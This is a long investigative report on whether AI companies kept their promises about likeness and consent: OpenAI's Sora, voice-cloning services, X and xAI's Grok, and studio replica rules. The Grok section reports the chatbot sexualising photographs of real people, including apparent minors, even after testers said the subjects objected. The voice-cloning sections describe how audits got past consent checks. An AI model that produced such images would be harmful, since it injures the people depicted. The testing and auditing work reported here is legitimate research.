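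The dispute over likenesses does not seem to be why OpenAI discontinued the Sora app. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the Disney agreement had collapsed without any money changing hands. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora team would focus on robotics research. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company had moved Sora's computing resources to a new model for coding and business products.

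Closing the app stopped people from making new clips in it more effectively than any filter could, but it did nothing about the clips already in circulation. People shown in those clips lost the page where they could review and delete videos of themselves, and elsewhere they depended on platforms that labelled AI content unevenly. OpenAI said it would permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora. This should protect those who had recorded their faces and voices, but it could also make old clips harder to trace if the deleted data includes the stored videos that OpenAI's internal search tools used for matching. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups complained the closure offered no redress for continuing harms.

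After the closure, researchers could also no longer test the October guardrails as users encountered them. They had had about six months to do so.

### Reports of a revival

In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was negotiating to bring the model back through a startup. Its founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, and Peebles, who had since left OpenAI. The startup would adapt Sora and sell tools to professional filmmakers, according to Negi's *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* (2026). OpenAI would receive a stake in the company, and neither side had commented publicly, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

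These accounts do not mention consent, and OpenAI's promise would not automatically carry over in a deal. The promise covered OpenAI's own service, and the company enforced it mainly through the cameo feature and filters around the model. Those filters could stay in place if the startup only sent requests to OpenAI's servers. If it received the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, it could run Sora itself without the filters. The two sides had not settled which kind of access the startup would get. Professional productions would normally get actors' consent by contract, which may protect the cast better than an app's settings, but those contracts would not cover people outside the production whom a filmmaker might want to imitate.

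### Verdict

OpenAI kept its promise to living performers only after its failure to do so was exposed. The order of events is clearer than for Instagram's labels, because OpenAI signed a statement that describes the failure, the complaint and the fix. The evidence that the fix worked is much weaker, consisting of one satisfied actor, a few press reports and some refused requests that predate the statement.

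OpenAI partly abandoned the promise for private individuals in March 2026, when it began accepting an uploader's word that a person had consented instead of requiring that person's own opt-in. Sora's closure a month later limited the consequences but did not restore the original rule. King's estate and others like it had a real grievance, but OpenAI did not break its promise in their case because it had never offered an opt-in for the dead.

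## Voice-cloning companies' rules on consent

OpenAI let Sora users vouch for the consent of people in their photographs, an arrangement that was already common in voice cloning. A voice-cloning service uses a short recording of someone speaking to generate new speech in the same voice from any text. Speechify, for example, asks for 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Many people have that much on social media, so a stranger rarely needs their help to clone their voice.

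### What the terms promise

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) quotes the published rules of six popular services as of May 2024. The editing tool Descript had the clearest rule and forbade users to imitate "the voice of a non-consenting speaker". ElevenLabs and Speechify prohibited only "deceptive or misleading" clones made without explicit consent, so a user who openly presented a clone as AI could arguably comply without the speaker's consent. The video tool Veed banned impersonation. Invideo AI banned misleading content but had no explicit rule on consent, and PlayHT had no explicit rule on either.

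Voice-cloning companies' consent rules bind their customers. A company that publishes such a rule implies that it will act against customers who break the rule, but it does not promise to check for consent before making a clone.

### Three ways to check

The least strict check is a tick box where users declare that they have the right to clone the voice. It gives the company grounds for closing an account later and may stop someone who had not thought about consent, but it does not stop anyone willing to lie.

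A stricter rule requires the speaker to record a consent statement by reading aloud a text that the service displays. An old interview or podcast will not contain those words, so existing audio is not enough. The check works only if the software confirms that the words match and that a live person is saying them.

Comparing the speakers tests whether the person who read the consent statement is the person in the audio to be cloned. Without this check, a user could read the statement in their own voice and then supply a recording of somebody else. Some services avoid the problem by building the clone from the statement itself. A comparison still fails if someone forges the statement in the victim's voice, because the two recordings will then match. The company also has to choose how close a match to require, since a stricter setting keeps out more similar voices but can also turn away honest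 customers with a cold or a bad microphone.

### Consumer Reports' assessment

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published the best-known audit of these checks on 10 March 2025 in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The group chose six free or cheap services with different safeguards against misuse. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by its director of technology policy, describes how the researchers took publicly available audio of a colleague and tried to clone the voice on each service. They also reviewed privacy policies and sent the companies questions, which some did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

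The researchers easily cloned their colleague's voice on ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. All four relied on a tick box or a similar self-declaration. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI required the user to record audio in real time.

Both of the stricter checks had weaknesses. Consumer Reports noted that a forged statement could satisfy Descript's check, and that Resemble AI's could not reliably tell a live speaker from a recording. The researchers exploited this to get a clone from Resemble AI, but IT Brew reported that it was not "compelling". Consumer Reports counted four services that had failed to take basic steps, while an NBC News report carried by NBC Miami also included Resemble AI and counted five with easily bypassed safeguards.

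Consumer Reports picked the six companies for their variety, so the four-out-of-six result is not an estimate for the whole industry. One staff member's voice is a small sample, but it is adequate for this question because a service with no technical check on consent will lack one whichever voice is tested.

The assessment also covered how easily a company could trace a customer who misused a clone. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, and a payment usually leaves a record. ElevenLabs, which was weak on consent, was therefore better able to trace an abuser than Descript, which was strong on consent. Consumer Reports recommended that companies have the speaker read a unique script to confirm consent and keep a credit card on file to make customers traceable. It also asked companies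 to watermark their audio, offer tools that detect it, and block phrases common in scams.

### The 2024 tests with politicians' voices

Ten months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tested the six services whose rules it collected, which it chose by web traffic. Researchers asked each service for five false statements, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats, in the voice of each of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the EU. They obtained convincing clips in 193 of 240 tests (80%).

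The 240 tests are not fully independent. A tool that has cloned a politician will usually read all five statements, so the effective sample is closer to 48, one for each pairing of tool and politician. The researchers judged for themselves whether each clip was convincing, although at least two had to agree, and they rejected 22 as unconvincing.

ElevenLabs, which had signed the elections accord that February, was the only company to block any politicians' voices outright. It refused all 25 requests for the five American and British politicians, but produced convincing clips for 14 of the 15 requests for the three EU politicians, shortly before the European Parliament elections.

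| Service | Convincing clips of politicians, 2024 (out of 40) | Consent check on a staff member's voice, 2025 | Did Consumer Reports clone the voice easily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | Self-declaration | Yes |
| Speechify | 40 | Self-declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | 40 | Self-declaration | Yes |
| Lovo | Not tested | Self-declaration | Yes |
| Descript | 34 | Recorded statement | No |
| Resemble AI | Not tested | Live recording | No |
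| Invideo AI | 38 | Not tested | – |
| Veed | 27 | Not tested | – |

ElevenLabs did best in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's audit and was among the worst in the later Consumer Reports audit, while Descript did poorly in the first and well in the second. The results differed because the audits tested different kinds of victims and attackers. ElevenLabs kept a list of protected voices, which can protect a president but not a Consumer Reports employee. Descript required a consent statement, which protects anyone from a casual impersonator, but the Center's researchers forged the statement and counted the result as a failure. Invideo AI and Veed also required a statement, and together the three tools produced convincing clips in 99 of 120 tests, against 94 of 120 for the three tools without one. Consent statements did almost nothing against people prepared to forge them, at least as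 companies ran the check in May 2024.

### What changed afterwards

ElevenLabs gave Consumer Reports the fullest account of its safeguards. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that the company listed customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA (a test meant to confirm who is speaking), and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block had evidently grown since 2024. The CAPTCHA cannot have applied to the kind of clone Consumer Reports made, because its researchers encountered no technical check on consent. ElevenLabs also said it was adding Content Credentials to its audio. These could help a platform label an uploaded clip, but they would not help someone who gets a scam call in a relative's cloned voice, because a phone call carries only the sound.

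Nobody appears to have repeated the Consumer Reports test on all six services. The one published retest, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), covers the free and paid versions of Speechify. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint. Speechify had added a script beside the tick box for the user to read aloud, but it accepted audio that did not match the script, and users could upload a file instead of recording.

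The testers cloned the voices of one private individual and one public figure, Joe Biden. They had the Biden clone repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocalls, which had told voters to stay at home. Speechify also read out several well-known scam scripts without a warning. The tick box required users to affirm that they were not submitting a celebrity's or politician's voice, but nothing enforced that either.

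The complaint is an advocacy document and does not report how many attempts the testers made. But three groups using different methods have cloned voices on Speechify without consent, in May 2024, March 2025 and July 2026. The script prompt may be new since 2025, in which case Speechify responded to criticism of its tick box by adding a check that only looks stronger.

Speechify's marketing also conflicts with its terms. The Consumer Federation of America quotes a Speechify page offering to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and a blog post promoting a Barack Obama voice simulator for uses that included pranks. Claburn reported in The Register in 2025 that PlayHT had also suggested pranks as a use for its voices. Prank calls normally depend on deceiving the person who answers, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on deceptive clones.

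### Regulators and courts

The best-known penalty over a cloned voice was a $6 million fine for the political consultant behind the Biden robocalls, an ElevenLabs customer. After the calls went out, the Federal Communications Commission outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*. That rule applies to callers, not to the companies that make voice-cloning tools.

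The Federal Trade Commission has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. It proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but Claburn found no sign of progress by March 2025. Consumer Reports asked the commission to finish the extension (*Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General*, 2025), and more than 75,000 people joined the call (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*).

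Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, argues that existing law may be enough. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The Consumer Federation of America applies this test to Speechify. It argues that people whose voices are cloned can lose money or reputation, and that they cannot avoid this because they are not customers and may never have heard of the company. On the third part of the test, it argues that a stronger consent check would cost little.

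The federation also calls the script prompt deceptive, since a reasonable user would assume that the software was checking the reading. This argument seems weaker insofar as it concerns the customer, since the main victim is the person whose voice the customer copies. Speechify could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The federation replies that Speechify is more than a host because it generates the audio itself.

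The complaint went to the commission and state attorneys general on 27 July 2026. By early December neither appeared to have taken public action on it.

Private lawsuits have mostly concerned what the companies themselves did with voices. Pollock Cohen's *Voice Cloning Apps Make It Easy for Criminals to Steal Your Voice* (2025), a law firm's notice, describes a class action by voice-over actors who accuse Lovo, a voice-cloning company, of cloning and selling their voices. A consent check on customers would not have prevented the alleged conduct.

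Other cases may settle how far the law protects a voice. In October 2026 a California judge let the former radio host David Greene proceed with his suit over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM, but has not decided whether Google copied his voice (Coats 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). In November Elvis Presley's estate company sued the music generator Suno under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a state law against unauthorised AI impersonation (So 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). The Consumer Federation of America relies on the same act against Speechify, so a ruling on Suno could matter to voice-cloning companies.

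### The case for light checks

Voice cloning has many honest uses. Publishers narrate audiobooks with it, editors fix misspoken words without another recording session, film companies dub actors into other languages, and people who can no longer speak use it to talk. If a company only asks users to tick a box confirming consent, they can all start at once, and each further step will lose the company some customers.

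Most of these uses could continue under a stricter check, because a narrator or an actor is available to read a sentence aloud. Descript required a statement and still offered clones free of charge, so the cost cannot be prohibitive. People who have already lost their speech and have only old recordings cannot read out a script, so a rule without exceptions would exclude the customers with the strongest claim to the technology. A company could have staff review those requests, in line with Consumer Reports' suggestion that firms consider supervising cloning instead of leaving it to users. The need for these exceptions does not justify letting everyone else confirm consent by ticking a box.

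A more serious objection is that anyone with modest technical skill can download a free, open voice-cloning model and run it without any consent check, so a fraudster whom one service turns away may go elsewhere. Gedye acknowledged to Claburn that this complicates matters, but thought it worthwhile to press American companies anyway. Brookman argues that in the great majority of cases he described, scammers used commercial products instead of building their own. This suggests that scammers find commercial products convenient now, but it doesn't show how many would give up if they lost access to those products.

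There is little good data on the harm from voice cloning, so nobody can estimate how much fraud a consent statement would prevent. The Federal Trade Commission received more than 845,000 reports of imposter scams in 2024 but has no separate figure for cloned voices. Many victims told Consumer Reports that the caller sounded exactly like a grandchild, but such calls fooled frightened relatives before voice cloning existed.

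That uncertainty is relevant to whether governments should require strict checks, but it is a poor defence for a company whose own terms require consent. The company can enforce its rule on its own site even though free software exists elsewhere. Some larger developers were more cautious. As of March 2025, Microsoft had withheld its VALL-E 2 voice model over possible misuse, and OpenAI had limited access to its Voice Engine. Holding back was easier for them than for a company that sells little besides voices.

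### Verdict

Descript, Resemble AI and ElevenLabs are all rated "partly kept" on their consent rules. Descript took a real step to confirm consent, which stopped simple copying but not forgery. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation, but its check was too easy to defeat for that description. ElevenLabs protected well-known people but took the user's word about everyone else. These ratings rest on tests from 2024 and early 2025, and any of the companies may have improved since.

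Outsiders cannot check whether Speechify enforces its consent rule, because the rule binds users and only the company knows whether it has ever closed an account for breaking it. Still, Speechify did not stop a clone for lack of consent in any of the three audits, and the outside evidence is worse for it than for any other service here. PlayHT had published no consent rule by May 2024, and there is too little evidence on Lovo's terms to judge them.

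## X and xAI's promise to stop Grok undressing people in photographs

Around New Year 2026, users of the chatbot Grok turned photographs of strangers into sexualised images, and did much of this in public. They did not even have to say that the people pictured had consented, whereas voice-cloning companies mostly rely on the customer's word about consent.

Grok comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through its own app and website, or by mentioning @Grok in a post on the social network X. Musk's SpaceX now owns both X and xAI, and has renamed xAI "SpaceX Super Intelligence".

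### What happened

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. X users increasingly replied to other people's photographs by asking the @Grok account to undress the people in them. These requests rose sharply on 29 December, just after Musk announced a feature for editing any picture on X with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

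The @Grok account replies in public, so an altered picture appeared in the thread under the original post, where the poster's followers could see it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Only about a quarter of the posts asked for an image, so these figures do not measure how many image requests targeted strangers. Bouchaud also found cases where a teenager had posted her own picture with a harmless request, and men in the replies then had Grok sexualise it.

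The first public admission was a post from the Grok account, quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Because the chatbot writes the account's posts, this is weak evidence of what xAI had decided. On 3 January, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He put the responsibility on users and did not promise to change the tool.

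### Three estimates of the scale

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the @Grok account generated in the same eight days, had a Google AI model classify them, and checked 100 by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images the account produced over a later, partly overlapping period. It used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, and people reviewed those that seemed to show children. The New York Times (2026) made its own, deliberately cautious estimate.

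| Source | Period | Sexualised images | Images appearing to show minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 in total |
| The New York Times | A few days around New Year | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, showing women | Not estimated |

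The 41% and 65% figures differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children and treated any photorealistic person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Either figure would still put the total in the millions.

None of the three estimates measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so its three million images may include pictures of invented people, users who asked for pictures of themselves, and people who were already wearing a bikini. The data therefore don't support commentators' descriptions of "millions of nonconsensual images." The estimates also leave out images made on Grok's app and website, which were more explicit.

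The figures for minors need the most care. Extrapolating from 101 images in a sample of 20,000 gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, before any mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud reviewed the apparent minors in a separate sample by hand and found that 30 of its 20,000 images showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is less than a third of the first sample's rate, though the dates and definitions differ. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats a central estimate as a minimum and changes the category, since the Center's definition includes swimwear and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. Even the lowest reading, a few dozen confirmed images in a partial sample from a single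 week, is a serious failure.

### What X promised in January

On 9 January X restricted the @Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. As with paid voice cloning, this made users easier to trace, but subscribers could still undress people. Verified users' share of the account's images rose from 22% before the change to virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) concluded that X had monetised the capability instead of removing it.

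X made its promise on 14 January, when it announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It said the block applied to subscribers too. It also announced restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name the places, so outsiders could not check that part.

The main block covered the @Grok account on X but not Grok's separate app or website. A week earlier, WIRED had reported, with AI Forensics, that people were using the website to make pornographic images and videos far more graphic than anything the account posted. Futurism (2026) noted that people could still make such material there for free on the day X began charging for the account's image tools.

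The promise was only partly voluntary. Sexual images of children were already illegal, and British and European law required X to deal with illegal content. But few laws forbid a picture of an adult in a bikini, so X promised more than most laws required. It made the promise two days after Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

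### The retests

AI Forensics found that the share of the @Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at New Year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop came before or on the day of the announcement, so the paywall and unannounced changes may have contributed as much as the measures X described. The share doesn't show how many such images the account still produced, and some of the people in them could be fictional, so the remaining images may not all be breaches of the promise.

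Within days of the announcement, reporters at WIRED and the Guardian could still use the Grok app and website to turn photographs of clothed people into sexualised images. AI Forensics reported the same on 20 January. It also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, including some images of people it suspected were minors, and passed them to French regulators. It did not say how it chose the conversations, so they cannot show what share of Grok's users were making such material.

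Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, retested Grok for an article the Irish Examiner published as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the subjects were colleagues, friends or strangers who had not agreed, though everyone pictured was taking part in the test.

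| Round | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 and 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the image to degrade the person. In one case Grok continued after a reporter wrote that the man in the picture had seen the results and was crying.

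The fall from 82% to 67% may be an improvement, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. X and xAI did not answer questions about any changes between the two rounds. Some requests failed because Grok returned an error, gave no response or drew somebody else, not because it refused. Only seven replies described the request as inappropriate.

Reuters ran the same or nearly the same requests through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. Grok's failures therefore cannot be excused on the grounds that no filter is perfect. A service cannot know whether a stranger in a photograph has consented, but the reporters had told Grok that the person had not. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test does not show how Grok handles the worst material. They also tested only the chatbot, not the public account, which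 Reuters agreed was no longer producing images at the earlier rate.

Evidence from later in the year is thinner and mostly second-hand. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported WIRED's finding in June that Grok was still hosting such images. This doesn't show that Grok was still making them, because a company can fix its generator and leave earlier output online. But *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported research that month in which users could still make new ones.

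In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and The New York Times published findings on child abuse material on X. Two summaries of their work disagree about Grok. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, wrote that the chatbot was still generating banned content, while the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, in *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, reported that X had brought Grok under control and that the remaining problem was what users posted. Both could be partly right if Grok refused most requests for banned content but fulfilled some. Repeating the Reuters test would be the quickest way to find out, but nobody has published a repeat.

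### The companies' defence

X gave its fullest account of the episode in November 2026, and *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes it at length. The company called sexual content involving minors abhorrent. It said the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened them. It also said it had built Grok's protections to refuse every request for explicit pictures of minors or of real people.

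Some users did try to get round the safeguards. Virginia's attorney general says that people openly traded prompts for doing so on X. In July xAI sued a user, accusing them of generating abuse material with Grok. The company also reports suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to Harrison Dupré, however, the centre has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked the information needed to act on them.

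The defence is a weak account of January. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with short, direct requests, so users had not needed to circumvent anything. The Reuters reporters did not disguise what they wanted either. Virginia cites xAI's published instructions for the model, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily imply that a person was underage. Vergnolle also points to staffing. The Washington Post reported on internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had tens of millions of monthly users.

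A better argument in the company's favour is that a strict block would also prevent legitimate uses. People edit pictures of themselves, swimwear sellers need pictures of models, and adults may lawfully make erotic images of invented people. These uses explain why a company might not want to ban revealing clothing from its image tool altogether, but not why the tool should alter a photograph after its user has said that the subject objects.

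### Regulators and courts

By early December 2026, eleven months after the images spread, no regulator or court had published a final decision against X or xAI over Grok's sexualised images. Ofcom was the first large regulator to open a formal case, and two American states filed the most recent lawsuits.

| Who acted | What they did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 12 January | Temporary measures |
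| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Open; narrowed in October; no provisional findings |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | Had not sued by 23 November |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| Jess Asato, British MP | Sued in June; sought a court order in July | Awaiting a ruling in late July |
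| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | Newly filed |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers X's duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to cut a service off from advertisers, payment companies or British internet users.

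In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children, without making any finding on them. It had discovered that accounts that had not proved their age could see some age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. That flaw had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom must still issue provisional findings and let X respond before it can reach a decision.

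The European Commission's case is based on X's duty under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce serious risks. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics noted that X had nevertheless named generative AI in general as a significant source of risk.

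The hard legal question is how much of Grok the act covers. AI Forensics says that Grok's separate app and website fall outside it, and warns that X could satisfy the regulator on the platform while the same capability stayed available there. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or so closely related to it that X had to include it in its reports. A ruling would affect every large platform with a built-in AI assistant. It could also give some legal weight to xAI's earlier promise, made by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That chapter covers risks from sexual images made without consent.

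Of the US cases, those brought by states bear most directly on whether X kept its promise. Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection laws, the first such suits by American states over Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia calls X's January statements about its new restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the images through the app and website. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

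Lawyers described this route from public promise to legal liability when the White House commitments appeared in 2023. X can reply that its statement was accurate because it covered only the @Grok account. Virginia would then have to persuade the court that ordinary users understood the statement more broadly, or rely on other statements about safety. Both states draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so the January retests may become evidence.

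Individuals have also sued. Asato, a Labour MP, had criticised Musk and Grok before users prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of her. In June she brought a High Court claim for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her. Such an order would go further than damages because it would make a voluntary safeguard binding, so xAI could not quietly remove it. But it would protect only her, and xAI could comply by adding her to a list of blocked faces, much as ElevenLabs protected the voices of well-known politicians.

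In Tennessee, three teenagers sued after abusers made sexual material from images that included school yearbook and homecoming photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that other plaintiffs say Grok produced naked images from pictures taken when they were children. Courts have not settled how laws on online platforms apply to these cases. Those laws generally assume that users create the harmful content and the company only hosts it, but here the company's own model made the image and its own account posted it.

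### The Take It Down Act and the EU ban

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-made images. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

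The act would not have stopped most of what happened in January. It covers publishing images, not generating them, so it does not require an AI company to refuse a request. It is also limited to nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis. Reuters chose its requests to stay on the lawful side of that line, so X's January promise still matters for images like these. Victims must find and report images before the removal duty applies, which is a heavy burden for someone whose picture hundreds of strangers have altered.

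The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, part of the AI Act, took effect at the start of December 2026. *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa* (Simões, 2026) presents the Grok controversy as the reason for the ban. The ban applies to the tool rather than the platform where images end up, so it can cover Grok's app and website even if the Digital Services Act does not. It should be simple to apply to an app sold to undress people, but for a general image tool such as Grok, regulators will have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which will probably require tests like the one Reuters ran.

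*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls on the EU to extend its ban to sites that direct people to nudification tools and to the misuse of models that anyone can download. Its search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Some of these links were only leftover search results, and eight members had manipulated images online at the time. The paper also notes that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate images and deepfakes in place.

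Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when the Commission had not finished enforcing the one it had. Enforcement has been slow, but the two laws require regulators to establish different things. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can examine whether X foresaw and reduced a risk on its platform, which takes a long investigation. Under a ban on a type of tool, regulators have a simpler question to answer, but only if somebody keeps testing the tools.

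### Verdict

X partly kept its January promise. The @Grok account produced far fewer sexualised images within two weeks of the peak, and Reuters confirmed the change on X. The failure was mainly in the Grok app and website, which the promise had left out. These kept altering photographs of real people, and in the Reuters test they did so even when users said the subjects objected.

X's November description of Grok's protections is broader, because it covers explicit images of any real person and is not limited to one account. The June reports are evidence against it, but they predate the statement, and the September evidence is contradictory. An auditor could test the claim in a few days using clothed photographs of willing colleagues.

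## Film and television studios' promises on digital replicas of performers

Virginia and Oregon are using consumer protection law to hold X to its statements about Grok. Film actors have a more direct way to enforce a studio's promise about their likeness if it is in a union contract. Studios have set rules for digital replicas (synthetic versions of real performers' voices or likenesses) in their own policies and in their contracts with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Studios can rewrite their policies at any time, but the union can take a studio to arbitration for breaching a contract.

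### Netflix's guidance to its production partners

In August 2025 Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners. Tubefilter (2025) lists five principles. Partners should not reproduce copyrighted material or use tools that store or train on production data, and should work in a secure environment where possible. Generated material should be temporary and stay out of the finished work. Partners should also not use AI "to replace or generate new talent performances or union-covered work without consent".

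The five principles in Netflix's guidance on generative AI are closer to a screening questionnaire than to a set of bans. According to the instructions quoted in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, a partner that can say yes to all five may only need to tell its Netflix contact. A partner that answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them has to ask for guidance, and may need written approval. Tubefilter, however, read the fourth principle as a ban on keeping generated material, and noted that Netflix had already kept some in its own work.

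Netflix's detailed rules are firmer on likeness. Partners need explicit, documented consent to create digital performers, voices or likenesses of real talent, Broadcast reported. Netflix also advises them to avoid prompts that refer to public figures or dead people without permission. It asks for caution when changing a performance's "emotional tone, delivery, or intent", including by altering an actor's lips to match new audio.

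Production companies assess their own plans, and Netflix staff see what the companies bring to them. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at the law firm Knobbe Martens, said that Netflix's guidance would ultimately depend on partners complying. Netflix wrote the guidance for production companies, so an actor whose replica a partner made without consent would have to rely on a contract or the law.

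Pulliam-Moore's *Netflix wants its partners to follow these rules when using gen AI* describes the backlash over *What Jennifer Did*, a 2024 Netflix true-crime documentary that seemed to use AI-generated images in place of archival photographs. The documentary did not breach Netflix's guidance, which did not exist yet. Viewers may spot an odd photograph, but they cannot tell from a film whether an actor signed a consent form.

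### What the 2023 contract requires

SAG-AFTRA won its rules on digital replicas in film and television in its 2023 contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains the rules to members.

A producer needs a performer's consent before using a replica in scenes or dialogue that the performer did not record. The producer must give a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", and an employed performer must be able to sign or initial that clause separately from the standard terms. If the studio wants to use the replica in another film, it must ask again when that film comes up, unless the film belongs to a set of projects identified in advance, such as a trilogy, in which the performer also works. According to a separate SAG-AFTRA question-and-answer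 sheet, the producer of a television series must describe the use in each episode. If a performer has died without consenting, the producer must ask the estate or the union.

The payment rule for principal performers is meant to stop studios from using replicas as a cheap substitute. When a studio uses a replica in the film it was made for, the studio must estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have worked in person, and pay for those days. An actor who earns $2,000 a day and whose replica does three days' work would get $6,000, plus any residuals (payments for reuse) that the same work would have earned in person. The studio pays nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered those days, or if the replica appears in a scene the actor also performed in person.

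| Kind of replica | Pay under the 2023 contract | Main change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal performer's, made through a job on the film | Estimated days of work; for use in another film, negotiable above a daily minimum | Same protections when the studio makes it from ordinary footage, without a scan |
| Principal performer's, made independently of any job on the film | Negotiable, with no minimum | Daily minimum, plus residuals |
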